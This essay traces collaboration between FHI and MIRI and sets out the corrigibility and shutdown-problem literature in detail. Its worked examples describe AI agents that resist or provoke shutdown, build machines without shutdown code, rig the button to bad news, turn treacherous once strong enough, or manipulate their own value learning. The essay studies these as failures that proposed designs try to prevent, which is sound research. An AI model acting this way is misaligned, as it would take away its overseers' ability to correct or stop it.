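Some papers are also hard to date because they took years to reach their final form. *Racing to the Precipice* began as an FHI technical report in 2013, but a journal received it in April 2015 and printed it in 2016. According to MIRI's *Revisions*, Soares and Levinstein presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* in March 2017 and edited it for a philosophy journal in November 2019. FHI dates the paper to 2016, and the journal version came out in 2020. Counting by final publication would therefore date this collaboration to 2020, at least three years after it began.

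Neither list has a joint paper that first appeared after 2019, but that is weak evidence that the two institutes stopped collaborating. MIRI listed only three articles between 2020 and 2023, and FHI closed in 2024. Between 2012 and 2019, nine of MIRI's 85 articles were joint. At that rate, a set of three articles would include no joint paper about 71% of the time.

Stuart Armstrong and Carey, who had linked the institutes, went on collaborating outside Oxford, but with the AI company DeepMind rather than with MIRI. The computer science bibliography dblp lists seven separate papers by Armstrong from 2020 to 2023, none with a co-author known to have been on MIRI's staff at the time. He wrote one of them, from 2020, with Leike, Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Three of its four authors had written papers in 2016 that both institutes listed. Carey's FHI papers of 2020 and 2021 also have co-authors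 from DeepMind, including Legg.

Shulman's earlier papers with Bostrom counted as joint work because of his link to MIRI. The two kept writing together after that link ended, with a paper on sharing the world with digital minds in 2020 and another on digital minds and society in 2022. MIRI lists neither paper.

Work also resumed on the grain of truth problem, which is to find a large class of strategies in which players who reason well about one another can each assign some probability to what the others will actually do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) is presented as the full version of the 2016 conference paper. It also corrects that paper, which had not fully solved the problem as game theorists first posed it. FHI no longer existed by then, and MIRI did not list the new version.

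### Armstrong, Shulman and Bostrom

Armstrong wrote seven of the seventeen papers and Shulman wrote five. They wrote two of these together, so ten papers have at least one of them as an author. Of the ten joint papers, each wrote four, and seven have at least one of them as an author.

Without those seven papers, three joint ones remain:

- *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky
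- *Why We Need Friendly AI*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom
- *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and Levinstein

The first is the only paper that Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the best-known writers at the two institutes, wrote together. If all four unclear papers were joint, three of them would also remain, because only the 2009 paper involves Armstrong or Shulman.

Armstrong, Shulman or both co-wrote seven of the ten joint papers, which looks like the pattern expected of bridging authors. Soares and Yudkowsky are the pair who cover the most of the 101 other articles on MIRI's list, and at least one of them wrote or co-wrote 35, about a third. The difference is large, but a set of only ten papers will often look concentrated by chance.

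Bostrom wrote the most joint papers, with five. Eight of the ten have Bostrom or Armstrong as an author, and seven have Armstrong or Shulman. Bostrom's presence is less surprising than Armstrong's or Shulman's, because he is also the most frequent author on FHI's own list.

Armstrong and Shulman account for most of the joint writing, but Yudkowsky matters more for keeping the network connected. Without Armstrong and Shulman, the institutes would still be linked, because Soares and Fallenstein have both written with Yudkowsky, who has written with Bostrom.

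Removing Bostrom as well leaves only two direct links between people at the two institutes. One joins Soares to Levinstein. The other joins Sotala to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote a paper with Armstrong in 2014. Neither clearly connects the main group at one institute to the main group at the other. Levinstein's only FHI co-author in these records is Armstrong, and Sotala is connected to MIRI's main group through Shulman. The clearest remaining route is through David Manheim, who wrote a paper with Garrabrant in 2018 and another with Sandberg in 2021.

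No joint paper has two or more authors from each institute. The ten papers involve eleven people, five at FHI and six at MIRI.

This makes it easy to weigh the joint papers by Newman's method. *Corrigibility* has four authors, so Armstrong's links to his three co-authors at MIRI each have a weight of 1/3 and add up to 1. The links between the institutes add up to 1 on any paper where one side has a single author, so the ten papers have a total weight of 10. MIRI's other co-written articles, together with the links between MIRI authors on *Corrigibility*, have a total weight of about 75.

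A rough modularity follows if FHI's internal links weigh about the same as MIRI's. The whole network then has a weight of 75 + 75 + 10 = 160, and each institute has half of the link ends, so

Q = 150/160 − 1/2 = 0.44.

If FHI's internal links weighed four times as much as MIRI's, Q would be about 0.30. The figure of 75 is somewhat too high because some of MIRI's listed authors worked elsewhere, but halving it for both institutes lowers the first result only to 0.38.

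### What the lists leave out

Each institute chose which papers to list, and neither followed a consistent rule. MIRI listed two papers that Armstrong wrote without anyone on its staff, but neither institute listed four other papers of his from 2017 and 2018 that are recorded in dblp, including one he wrote with Levinstein. If FHI left out papers by its own full-time researchers, the lists may be missing joint papers too.

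FHI's list includes work from before the institute existed, but omits the paper that Sandberg wrote with Shulman in 2010. It also shortens some author lists to "et al." and names no authors for other papers, so some MIRI co-authors may not appear.

The bibliographic database dblp would not have solved the problem, because it has only five of the seven papers by Armstrong in the table. It lacks the 2009 paper and *How We're Predicting AI*, the first of his joint papers that is certain to date from his time at FHI. Its list of his papers also seems to include a namesake's work, since one is about an augmented-reality ghost-hunting game.

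Less formal writing is also missing from both institutes' lists. In November 2013, for example, Shulman and Nick Beckstead, whose papers appear on FHI's list from that year, wrote a long forum post on how to choose causes for philanthropy.

Researchers at the two institutes also contributed to each other's work without co-authoring papers. Hubinger and colleagues thanked Armstrong, Shulman and two other FHI researchers, Toby Ord and Eric Drexler, for comments on drafts. Before the first joint paper, Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. A search for shared titles misses this collaboration because MIRI lists the chapters and FHI lists the book.

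People also moved from MIRI's circle to FHI's. MIRI lists a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, whom FHI hired the following year. Grace wrote for MIRI before she gave FHI as her address, and Carey worked at MIRI before FHI began to list his papers. Researchers who move bring their ideas and reading habits with them, but a paper they then write with new colleagues in Oxford counts as FHI's alone.

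## What did the corrigibility paper carry from one institute to the other?

*Corrigibility*, which Stuart Armstrong wrote with three MIRI researchers, carried ideas in both directions. Armstrong had devised a method at FHI for making an AI system indifferent to whether anyone switches it off. The MIRI researchers took up the method in the paper, and together with Armstrong they showed that their version fails. Researchers in Oxford and elsewhere then adopted the paper's name for the problem and its requirements for a solution.

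### Armstrong's method

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, watched by a guard who can blow it up. A clever enough AI would take control of the detonator or the guard before misbehaving. For this point Armstrong cited a chapter by MIRI's Yudkowsky and an Oxford paper still in preparation, so the problem came partly from MIRI.

He assumed that the AI chooses actions by a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. His method places a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, between the detonator and the explosives. Almost always X = 1 and the explosives go off. Very rarely X = 0 and they fail. The designers then replace the utility u of each world in which X = 1 with

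v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

- E₁ is the set of worlds that share a particular history up to X and in which X = 1.
- E₀ is the set of worlds with the same history in which X = 0.
- U is the average utility of a set, weighted by probability.

All other worlds keep their old values. Suppose the guard is certain to press the detonator, and the explosives then work 99.9% of the time. The AI values an explosion at 0 and survival at 80, and disarming the explosives beforehand would lower its utility by 5. With its original utilities, leaving them armed is worth 0.08 on average and disarming them is worth 75. After the change, an explosion counts as 0 − 0 + 80 = 80. Leaving the explosives armed is now worth 80, more than the 75 from disarming them, so the AI leaves them armed.

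Armstrong proved that the AI's choices before X is determined do not depend on the probability that X = 1. The designers need to be able to edit the AI's utility function, but they don't need to understand the goals it encodes. He warned that an AI able to redesign itself might still undermine the arrangement.

Armstrong also posted the idea on LessWrong, where readers looked for flaws in it. In the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, one reader pointed out that the AI would behave as if it were certain the explosives would fail. Armstrong agreed, but he preferred changing an AI's goals to giving it a belief that it might discover was false. The reader replied that ignoring the explosives would make little difference, because such an AI would still pretend to cooperate until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong conceded most of this argument.

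Another reader objected that an indifferent AI could buy a lottery ticket and arrange to be killed if it lost. It would survive only if it won, so the compensation for death would seem to equal a winner's utility. Armstrong answered that his formula compares only worlds with the same history up to X. By the time X happens, the AI has already lost the lottery in both sets of worlds, so dying gains it nothing. The reader accepted this, but much the same objection succeeded against the formula in *Corrigibility*.

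### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, even though rational agents have reasons to resist by default. Such a system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not try to deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It keeps itself correctable as it changes, and builds new agents only if they are corrigible too.

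"Corrigibility" rejects two simple ways to make an AI accept correction. One is to make the AI uncertain about its goals. An AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The other is to add penalties for deception, but the AI would then look for kinds of manipulation that the penalties do not cover.

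A shutdown button gave them a small version of the problem that they could treat mathematically. The agent takes a first action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent takes a final action. The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards it for shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function, U, that meets five requirements:

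1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent can act to prevent a press if shutting down is worth too little to it, or to cause one if shutting down is worth too much. An agent that could not reach its own button might deliberately do harm to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

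They therefore adapted Armstrong's compensation. After a press, the agent's utility becomes U_S + f(a), where a is its first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E is the expected value. The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if the button had not been pressed. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Since f(a) is already fixed when the agent chooses its final action, the agent still chooses the action with the highest U_S, which is to shut down.

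In this invented example, an agent can leave its button alone, guard it so that a press is unlikely, or provoke the programmers into pressing it. Guarding and provoking each reduce the agent's normal work by 1 unit. The last three columns give the expected utility of each action.

| First action | Chance of a press | U_N without a press | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 20 | With f added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
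| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 10 |
| Guard it | 10% | 9 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

The agent prevents a press when shutdown is worth 0 and provokes one when it is worth 20. With the correction, each action has exactly the value it would have without a press, so the agent does neither. Fixing the value of shutdown at 10 would also work in this example, but the term f adjusts the value as the agent's prospects change. An agent that had just won a lottery, for instance, would need more compensation for shutdown than before.

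### Why the correction fails

The correction does not meet the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent in the example must also write software for some construction machines. If the machines obey shutdown commands, the agent's normal work is worth 10. Leaving out the shutdown code saves a little effort and raises that value to 10.1, but the machines would then keep running after the button is pressed, a disaster worth −1,000 under U_S. The correction becomes 10.1 + 1,000 = 1,010.1, which offsets the disaster and leaves the disobedient machines worth 10.1 to the agent whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent therefore builds them. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so however small the gain and however large the disaster.

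They noticed that the last two requirements conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser before anyone presses the shutdown button will not give up anything to make sure that it, or its machines, can still shut down afterwards.

A coin toss shows another failure. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value of U_N without a press is then 10, and f gives the agent the same amount after a press, so building the arm is worth 10. The agent behaves as if promising to shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news. If it could not press the button itself, it might commit to destructive acts after any bad news so that the programmers would press it.

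This closely resembles the lottery trick, which Armstrong's 2010 formula blocks. Under that formula, a press after tails would earn the agent only the value of a world where the coin also landed tails but the shutdown signal failed. That value is 0, so the arm would be worth 5, no more than watching. The formula in *Corrigibility* drops the chance event outside the agent's control and depends on the press itself, which the agent can arrange. *Corrigibility* calls its formula "a variation" on Armstrong's technique but does not explain this change.

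"Corrigibility" says that Armstrong's own version keeps an agent from building machines without the safeguard, but makes it act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Armstrong was less sure that his version avoided the first problem. In another paper for the same workshop, he listed it among the problems with indifference, and thought that "a small tweak" might solve them. He was an author of both papers, so the difference is not a disagreement between Oxford and MIRI.

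Soares and colleagues suggested that reasoning differently about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem, but they expected the problem with the machines to be harder. Even defining shutdown is difficult. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping its machines at once, but parts of it might have to keep running for days to take the building down safely.

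### What each institute contributed

*Corrigibility* has eight references, five of them about AI. FHI researchers wrote three of the five: Armstrong's other workshop paper, an article by Bostrom and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky wrote one, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote the other. The indifference method comes from Armstrong. Bostrom's book is the source of the term "treacherous turn", for an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop. The paper cites Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro for the claim that rational agents protect their goals.

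"Corrigibility" cites no earlier work for its definition of corrigibility, the five requirements or the model with two utility functions. These probably came mostly from MIRI, since three of the four authors worked there and MIRI funded the research. When MIRI announced the paper, it named its own research team first and "also Stuart Armstrong". But the paper doesn't record who wrote which part, so this division is a guess.

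The reference list also makes the method look newer than it was. It omits the 2010 report and credits indifference to a forthcoming paper by Armstrong, "AI Motivated Value Selection", which was published under a different title. Someone following the citation would find a paper from 2015 and might conclude that the two institutes had developed the idea at the same time.

### Agents that learn their values

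In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) turned from shutdown to agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent might manipulate the learning process. In his example, an agent gives equal odds to two moral theories, one that values baking cakes and one that values causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which theory is right before it acts.

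If the agent judges its future acts by its present values, it won't ask. An answer of "cake" would lead it to bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. An answer of "death" would lead it to cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 it gets from causing three deaths without asking. If it instead judges each future act by the values it will have by then, asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so it asks.

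That repair isn't enough if the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake". Such an agent values asking at 1 and not asking at 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. Armstrong added the condition that no action may change the agent's expectation of which values are correct, even given any particular fact. He called this "conservation of expected ethics", but didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies it.

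He then extended indifference to a change of goals. When an agent switches from utility function u to v, its utility becomes

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails).

The agent pursues u fully before the switch and v fully afterwards, and gains nothing by preventing the switch or bringing it about. Here Armstrong kept the 2010 chance event that very rarely blocks the signal to switch. An odd weakness is that the agent will sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

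Eleven of this paper's 18 references are about AI. Two of those eleven, *Corrigibility* and Yudkowsky's chapter, have authors on MIRI's staff, which gives a reference share of 18%. That share leaves out some borrowing. Armstrong adapted his condition from "conservation of expected evidence", a phrase he credited, in a footnote, to a LessWrong post. He also thanked at least four people from MIRI, including all three of his co-authors on *Corrigibility*.

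Carey examined another kind of value learner, from the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) framework. The AI tries to serve a person's goals, which it doesn't know and has to learn from what the person does. Earlier researchers had shown that such a system has a reason to accept a request to shut down, because the request is evidence of what the person wants. Carey showed that this reason can disappear if the programmers have made a mistake.

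In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the AI value the −50 outcome at +54. So in 5% of cases, the AI takes a disastrous action and ignores any order to stop. These cases lower the expected result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses on average whatever orders they give.

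Forcing the AI to obey the button raises the expected result to 0.9, but only if the AI can't avoid the button. Carey tried a deliberately simple form of utility indifference, which rewards the AI as much for shutting down as it would expect to get by continuing once it reached the button. The AI accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it any worse off, but if avoidance brings even a slight benefit, such as spare parts from the button, it goes around and the disaster returns. Carey therefore wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that would work even when the rest of the program contained serious errors.

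Carey's MIRI-supported paper has only four references. Two are Armstrong's 2010 report and *Corrigibility*, so half of its references have an FHI author.

### Agents that learn from interruptions

Most practical learning systems do not start with a utility function. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong considered a robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside a warehouse than for sorting boxes inside. Whenever it rains, a worker switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though nobody intended this.

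"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of a feature of the world. An agent is safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to choose the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

They gave a simple example in which each reward counts half as much as the one before. The first plan earns 1 at every step, for a total value of 2, and the second earns 0.9, for a total of 1.8. If people interrupt the first plan at a certain point at least half the time, its value falls to 1.75 or less. An agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will therefore switch to the second plan.

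Whether an agent makes this mistake depends on how it learns. The Q-learning algorithm estimates an action's value as if the agent will choose the best available action next, so forced actions do not distort its estimates in the long run. The Sarsa algorithm uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, unless it is changed to use the action the agent would have chosen for itself. They also proved that an idealised agent that learns to act well in any predictable environment a computer could simulate can be modified to be safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense.

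Orseau and Armstrong's results concern long-run learning and assume that the designers have chosen the right reward. *Corrigibility* assumes instead that the programmers' first utility function may be wrong. Even so, Orseau and Armstrong presented their work as the next step in the same line of research. They credited Armstrong with the first attempt at the problem and Soares and colleagues with applying his idea to a large class of agents. Their bibliography entry for Armstrong describes a work that doesn't exist, because it combines the title of the 2010 report with the workshop and year of the 2015 paper.

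Yudkowsky (2017) accepted the connection in *Interruptibility*. He described interruptibility as part of the corrigibility problem and called Orseau and Armstrong's paper "groundbreaking".

### From requirements to a solution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, replaced the informal definition of corrigibility with one that they could use in proofs. Carey was by then in Oxford's statistics department, and Tom Everitt was at DeepMind. They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

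- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** it makes sure that the person asks whenever, on the information they have, stopping would be better than continuing.
- **Caution:** shutting it down does no harm on average.

They proved that such an AI never leaves the person worse off on average. When continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop and it obeys. Otherwise continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution guarantees that stopping does no harm. Caution also prevents an AI from escaping shutdown by making itself indispensable.

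Their definition covers only what an AI does, whereas *Corrigibility* also covers what it attempts. Their definition is therefore easier to test, but it allows some manipulation. It would permit an AI to talk people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, as long as the overall result was good.

Carey and Everitt found that utility indifference gives only a weaker form of this property, and only under strong assumptions. One assumption is that the AI can still shut down whatever it started earlier, which rules out the failure with the construction machines by assumption. They found "causal indifference", which Jessica Taylor of MIRI had proposed in 2016, more promising. It scores each plan both as if nobody presses the button and as if somebody does, and ignores any effect the plan has on whether anyone presses it.

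In the earlier example, the machines without shutdown code now score 10.1 − 1,000 = −989.9. If safely shutting down is worth 0, the obedient machines score 10, so the agent builds those. The agent also gains nothing from the arm that presses the button after tails, because supposing that nobody presses the button gives no information about how the coin landed. Causal indifference therefore fixes both failures in these examples, but it gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed.

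Carey and Everitt also proposed an algorithm that picks the best plan among those meeting all three conditions. But checking vigilance and caution requires a description of what people really value, and they admit that anyone who could write one could simply tell the AI to pursue those values.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a method that does not need this knowledge. It first lets the agent freely reject any correction, so the agent has no reason to spend effort avoiding one. It then rewards each action with the value it would have had if the agent had rejected corrections, plus a tiny bonus for accepting them. The agent considers only this immediate reward.

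Suppose a task is worth 10 and unplugging the off switch subtracts 1. An agent with ordinary goals values rejecting corrections at 10 and unplugging the switch at 9. It might value accepting corrections at only 5, because it may then not finish the task. After Hudson's change, doing the task and accepting corrections is worth 10 plus the bonus, so it becomes the best choice.

Hudson proved that this works for any goal that doesn't include avoiding corrections for its own sake, and that the agent performs as well as before until a correction arrives. The method meets four of the five requirements in *Corrigibility*, and an extension covers the remaining one, about building other agents. The extension works only if someone can identify which actions create agents that people can't correct. The proof also doesn't rule out actions that happen to block corrections without hindering the agent's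 goal, because the agent has no strict reason to avoid them.

Hudson tested the method in two simple grid worlds, without using a language model. In one, an agent had to disable false shutdown signals on its way to a goal but accept genuine ones. Agents trained with the new method usually did so, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did.

### Which papers do later authors cite?

The table shows which earlier papers each later paper cites. A dash marks a paper's own column or a paper that came out later.

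| Citing authors | Armstrong's 2010 report | Armstrong's 2015 paper | *Corrigibility* | *Safely Interruptible Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | No | Yes | – | – |
| Armstrong, 2015 | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 | Mixed entry | Mixed entry | Yes | – |
| Carey, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carey and Everitt, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hudson, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

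All five papers that cite *Corrigibility* also cite Armstrong's own work on indifference. Those published from 2017 on cite his 2010 report, not the 2015 paper that *Corrigibility* credits. Hudson says explicitly that the indifference proposal in *Corrigibility* builds on Armstrong's report.

Three broader works, chosen because each has a passage on shutdown, show a different pattern:

- *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits indifference to Armstrong and to his paper with Orseau. Its paragraph on the method does not mention *Corrigibility*.
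- *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes its definition of corrigibility from Soares and colleagues and cites Carey for the failure of value learners.
- *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) also credits the problem to Soares and colleagues, describes it as still open, and compares its own definition of shutdown with that of Carey and Everitt.

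Authors who work on the indifference method thus tend to cite both sources. Those who mention the subject briefly may cite Armstrong for the method or *Corrigibility* for the problem. Eight hand-picked works are too few to give a reliable percentage, and a random sample of 20 or 30 citing papers could show a different pattern.

In this small set, Armstrong or Carey wrote or co-wrote four of the five papers that cite both *Corrigibility* and Armstrong's Oxford work, and both men had ties to both institutes. Only the fifth paper, Hudson's, is by someone else. A work that cites only *Corrigibility* still cites an FHI author, but the usual short form, "Soares et al.", leaves out Armstrong's name.

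## Which subjects did the two institutes share, and which did each pursue alone?

Researchers at FHI and MIRI wrote together about when advanced AI might arrive, how developers might race to build it, what people might owe it and how to control it. MIRI did its work on mathematical logic almost alone. FHI worked without MIRI on biosecurity and population ethics, and almost entirely without it on human enhancement and AI governance.

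### Forecasting

The two institutes shared more papers on forecasting than on any other subject. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) examined 257 published predictions about AI, made from the 1950s onwards. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers working for MIRI, had collected them. Ninety-five gave some indication of when machines would match human thinking, and Armstrong and Sotala assigned a single date to each of these.

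They drew three main conclusions. Experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. People tended to predict that AI was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were writing. They did not tend to predict that it would arrive just before their own deaths, as a popular joke had it.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had a column for how each person had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read that column as a list of experts, so AI researchers who gave reasons for their dates counted as non-experts. Five people, including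 the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them. Grace published his figures, in which "AGI researchers" are people trying to build artificial general intelligence:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in 75 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
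| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups look different after all, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. His other two conclusions held up better. Every group except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also reports almost no correlation between people's ages and how far away they thought AI was (r = −0.017). If people expected AI just before they died, older people would have predicted that it was fewer years away.

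Sotala (2016) attributed the error to a miscommunication about how he had coded the data, and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public. MIRI added a warning to its copy of the paper in October 2017, five years after publication. Joint work can reduce independence. In this case, MIRI supplied the data and researchers at both institutes co-authored the paper, so neither institute had a separate result that might have exposed the mistake.

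Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) used the same dataset in a second paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They examined five cases, from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, to Omohundro's claim that most advanced AI systems would develop similar drives. They again judged experts' timelines unreliable. That judgment does not depend only on the faulty comparison, because experts who contradict one another can't all be right. Sotala's affiliation is clearer than the earlier table suggested. The 2012 paper gives MIRI as his address, and MIRI stated that he contributed to the 2014 paper while a researcher there.

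Two other joint papers concern how AI might arrive. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered a world in which computers become powerful enough for human-level AI before anyone can write the software. Once someone wrote it, cheap hardware could run many copies at once, so the change would be more sudden than if hardware had been the obstacle.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined the argument that engineers should be able to build intelligence because blind evolution produced it. One objection is that people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if this happened on only one planet in a trillion, so we can learn little from our own existence about how hard the process was. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this problem, such as abilities that evolved separately in several animal lineages. They concluded that the objection fails completely or in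 part, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 replied. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. The figure was 122 years for a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

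The survey's 2023 successor estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 round's date, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The two wordings still produced dates about 69 years apart. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

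The 2016 survey drew more on work from Oxford than from MIRI. Grace and colleagues based their definition of advanced AI on the one Müller and Bostrom had used at FHI to poll four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, as reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They also thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work. But they cited Grace's 2013 MIRI report on how fast algorithms improve as well.

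### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

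In an example with two teams, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and e = 1, which means each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** Both teams choose s = 0.5. If one of them cut its safety to 0.4, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 60%, but its chance of winning safely would fall from 25% to 24%. The risk of disaster is 50%.
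- **Everyone knows both capabilities.** The weaker team abandons all precautions, because it gains nothing by losing carefully. The stronger team can then afford only as much safety as it has lead. The average lead is 1/3, so the average risk is about 67%.

This race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about their capabilities, which the three authors found surprising. Reducing enmity between the teams lowers the risk. When enmity is at e = 0.5, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities both choose full safety, and the risk disappears. Adding teams can increase the risk, especially if cutting corners matters more than skill.

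*Racing to the Precipice* leaves treaties, inspections and bargaining out of its model, so it can explain why a race might be dangerous but not how to stop one. Shulman and Armstrong had already addressed how to stop a race in their 2009 paper on arms control. Sandberg places *Racing to the Precipice* at the start of FHI's work on AI governance, which makes it the closest the two institutes came to a joint paper in that field.

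### Ethics

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky moved from familiar problems to strange ones. They began with a bank whose software rejects black mortgage applicants more often than white ones, although the applicants' race is not among its inputs. If the software is a complicated neural network, the bank may be unable to find out why.

They then asked when a machine would itself deserve moral consideration. They argued that if two beings have the same abilities and conscious experience, it makes no moral difference what they are made of or how they came into existence. A conscious program would therefore matter as much as a person with the same mind. Some ordinary rules would still need rethinking. If a program thinks a thousand times faster than a human, for example, a one-year prison sentence might feel to it like a thousand years.

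Bostrom and Yudkowsky end their chapter by discussing machines more intelligent than people. They wanted a machine whose ethics could improve on those of its makers, because an AI built by the ancient Greeks to follow their moral code for ever would have preserved slavery. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a shorter piece for general readers, Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued that machines smarter than people would shape the future according to their own goals, so designers need to get those goals right beforehand.

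Only FHI continued the work on moral status. Sandberg describes an FHI programme on digital minds, led by Robert Long, and two later papers on the subject by Bostrom and Shulman. No other title on MIRI's list is about what people might owe to machines.

Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* is the only joint paper on human enhancement. They estimated how much parents could raise a child's intelligence by using a genetic test to choose among embryos. Choosing the best of two embryos would add at most about 4 IQ points over the average, and choosing the best of ten about 11. Repeating the process over several generations of cells in a laboratory could have a much larger effect.

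### Decision theory

Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes its title from an old story. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting, because Death had predicted he would go there.

Under causal decision theory, a leading theory of rational choice, people should judge an action only by what it would cause. The man can't change Death's prediction, so he treats it as fixed. But as soon as he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think Death is there, which makes Damascus look better. If he decides to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason.

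Suppose survival is worth 1,000 and the man can pay 1 to have a coin that Death cannot predict choose the city. A causal reasoner who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city values each city at 500 and the coin at 499. He refuses the coin, makes a predictable choice and dies. Levinstein and Soares preferred functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that an accurate predictor has also worked through. On this view, Death will be in whichever city the man's reasoning picks, so choosing either city is worth 0. The coin is still worth 499, so he should pay for it.

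MIRI developed this theory in papers including Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) and a longer 2017 paper on functional decision theory by Yudkowsky and Soares. FHI's separate work on decisions, mostly by Armstrong, dealt with how people should act when they are unsure which of several identical observers they are. The joint paper therefore brought an Oxford philosopher into MIRI's project rather than merging the two projects.

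Levinstein and Soares also admitted a gap in their theory. The theory needs an account of what would follow if a mathematical procedure had given a different output from the one it does give, even though a different output is logically impossible. In much of its work on logic, MIRI tried to make sense of such questions.

### Machine learning

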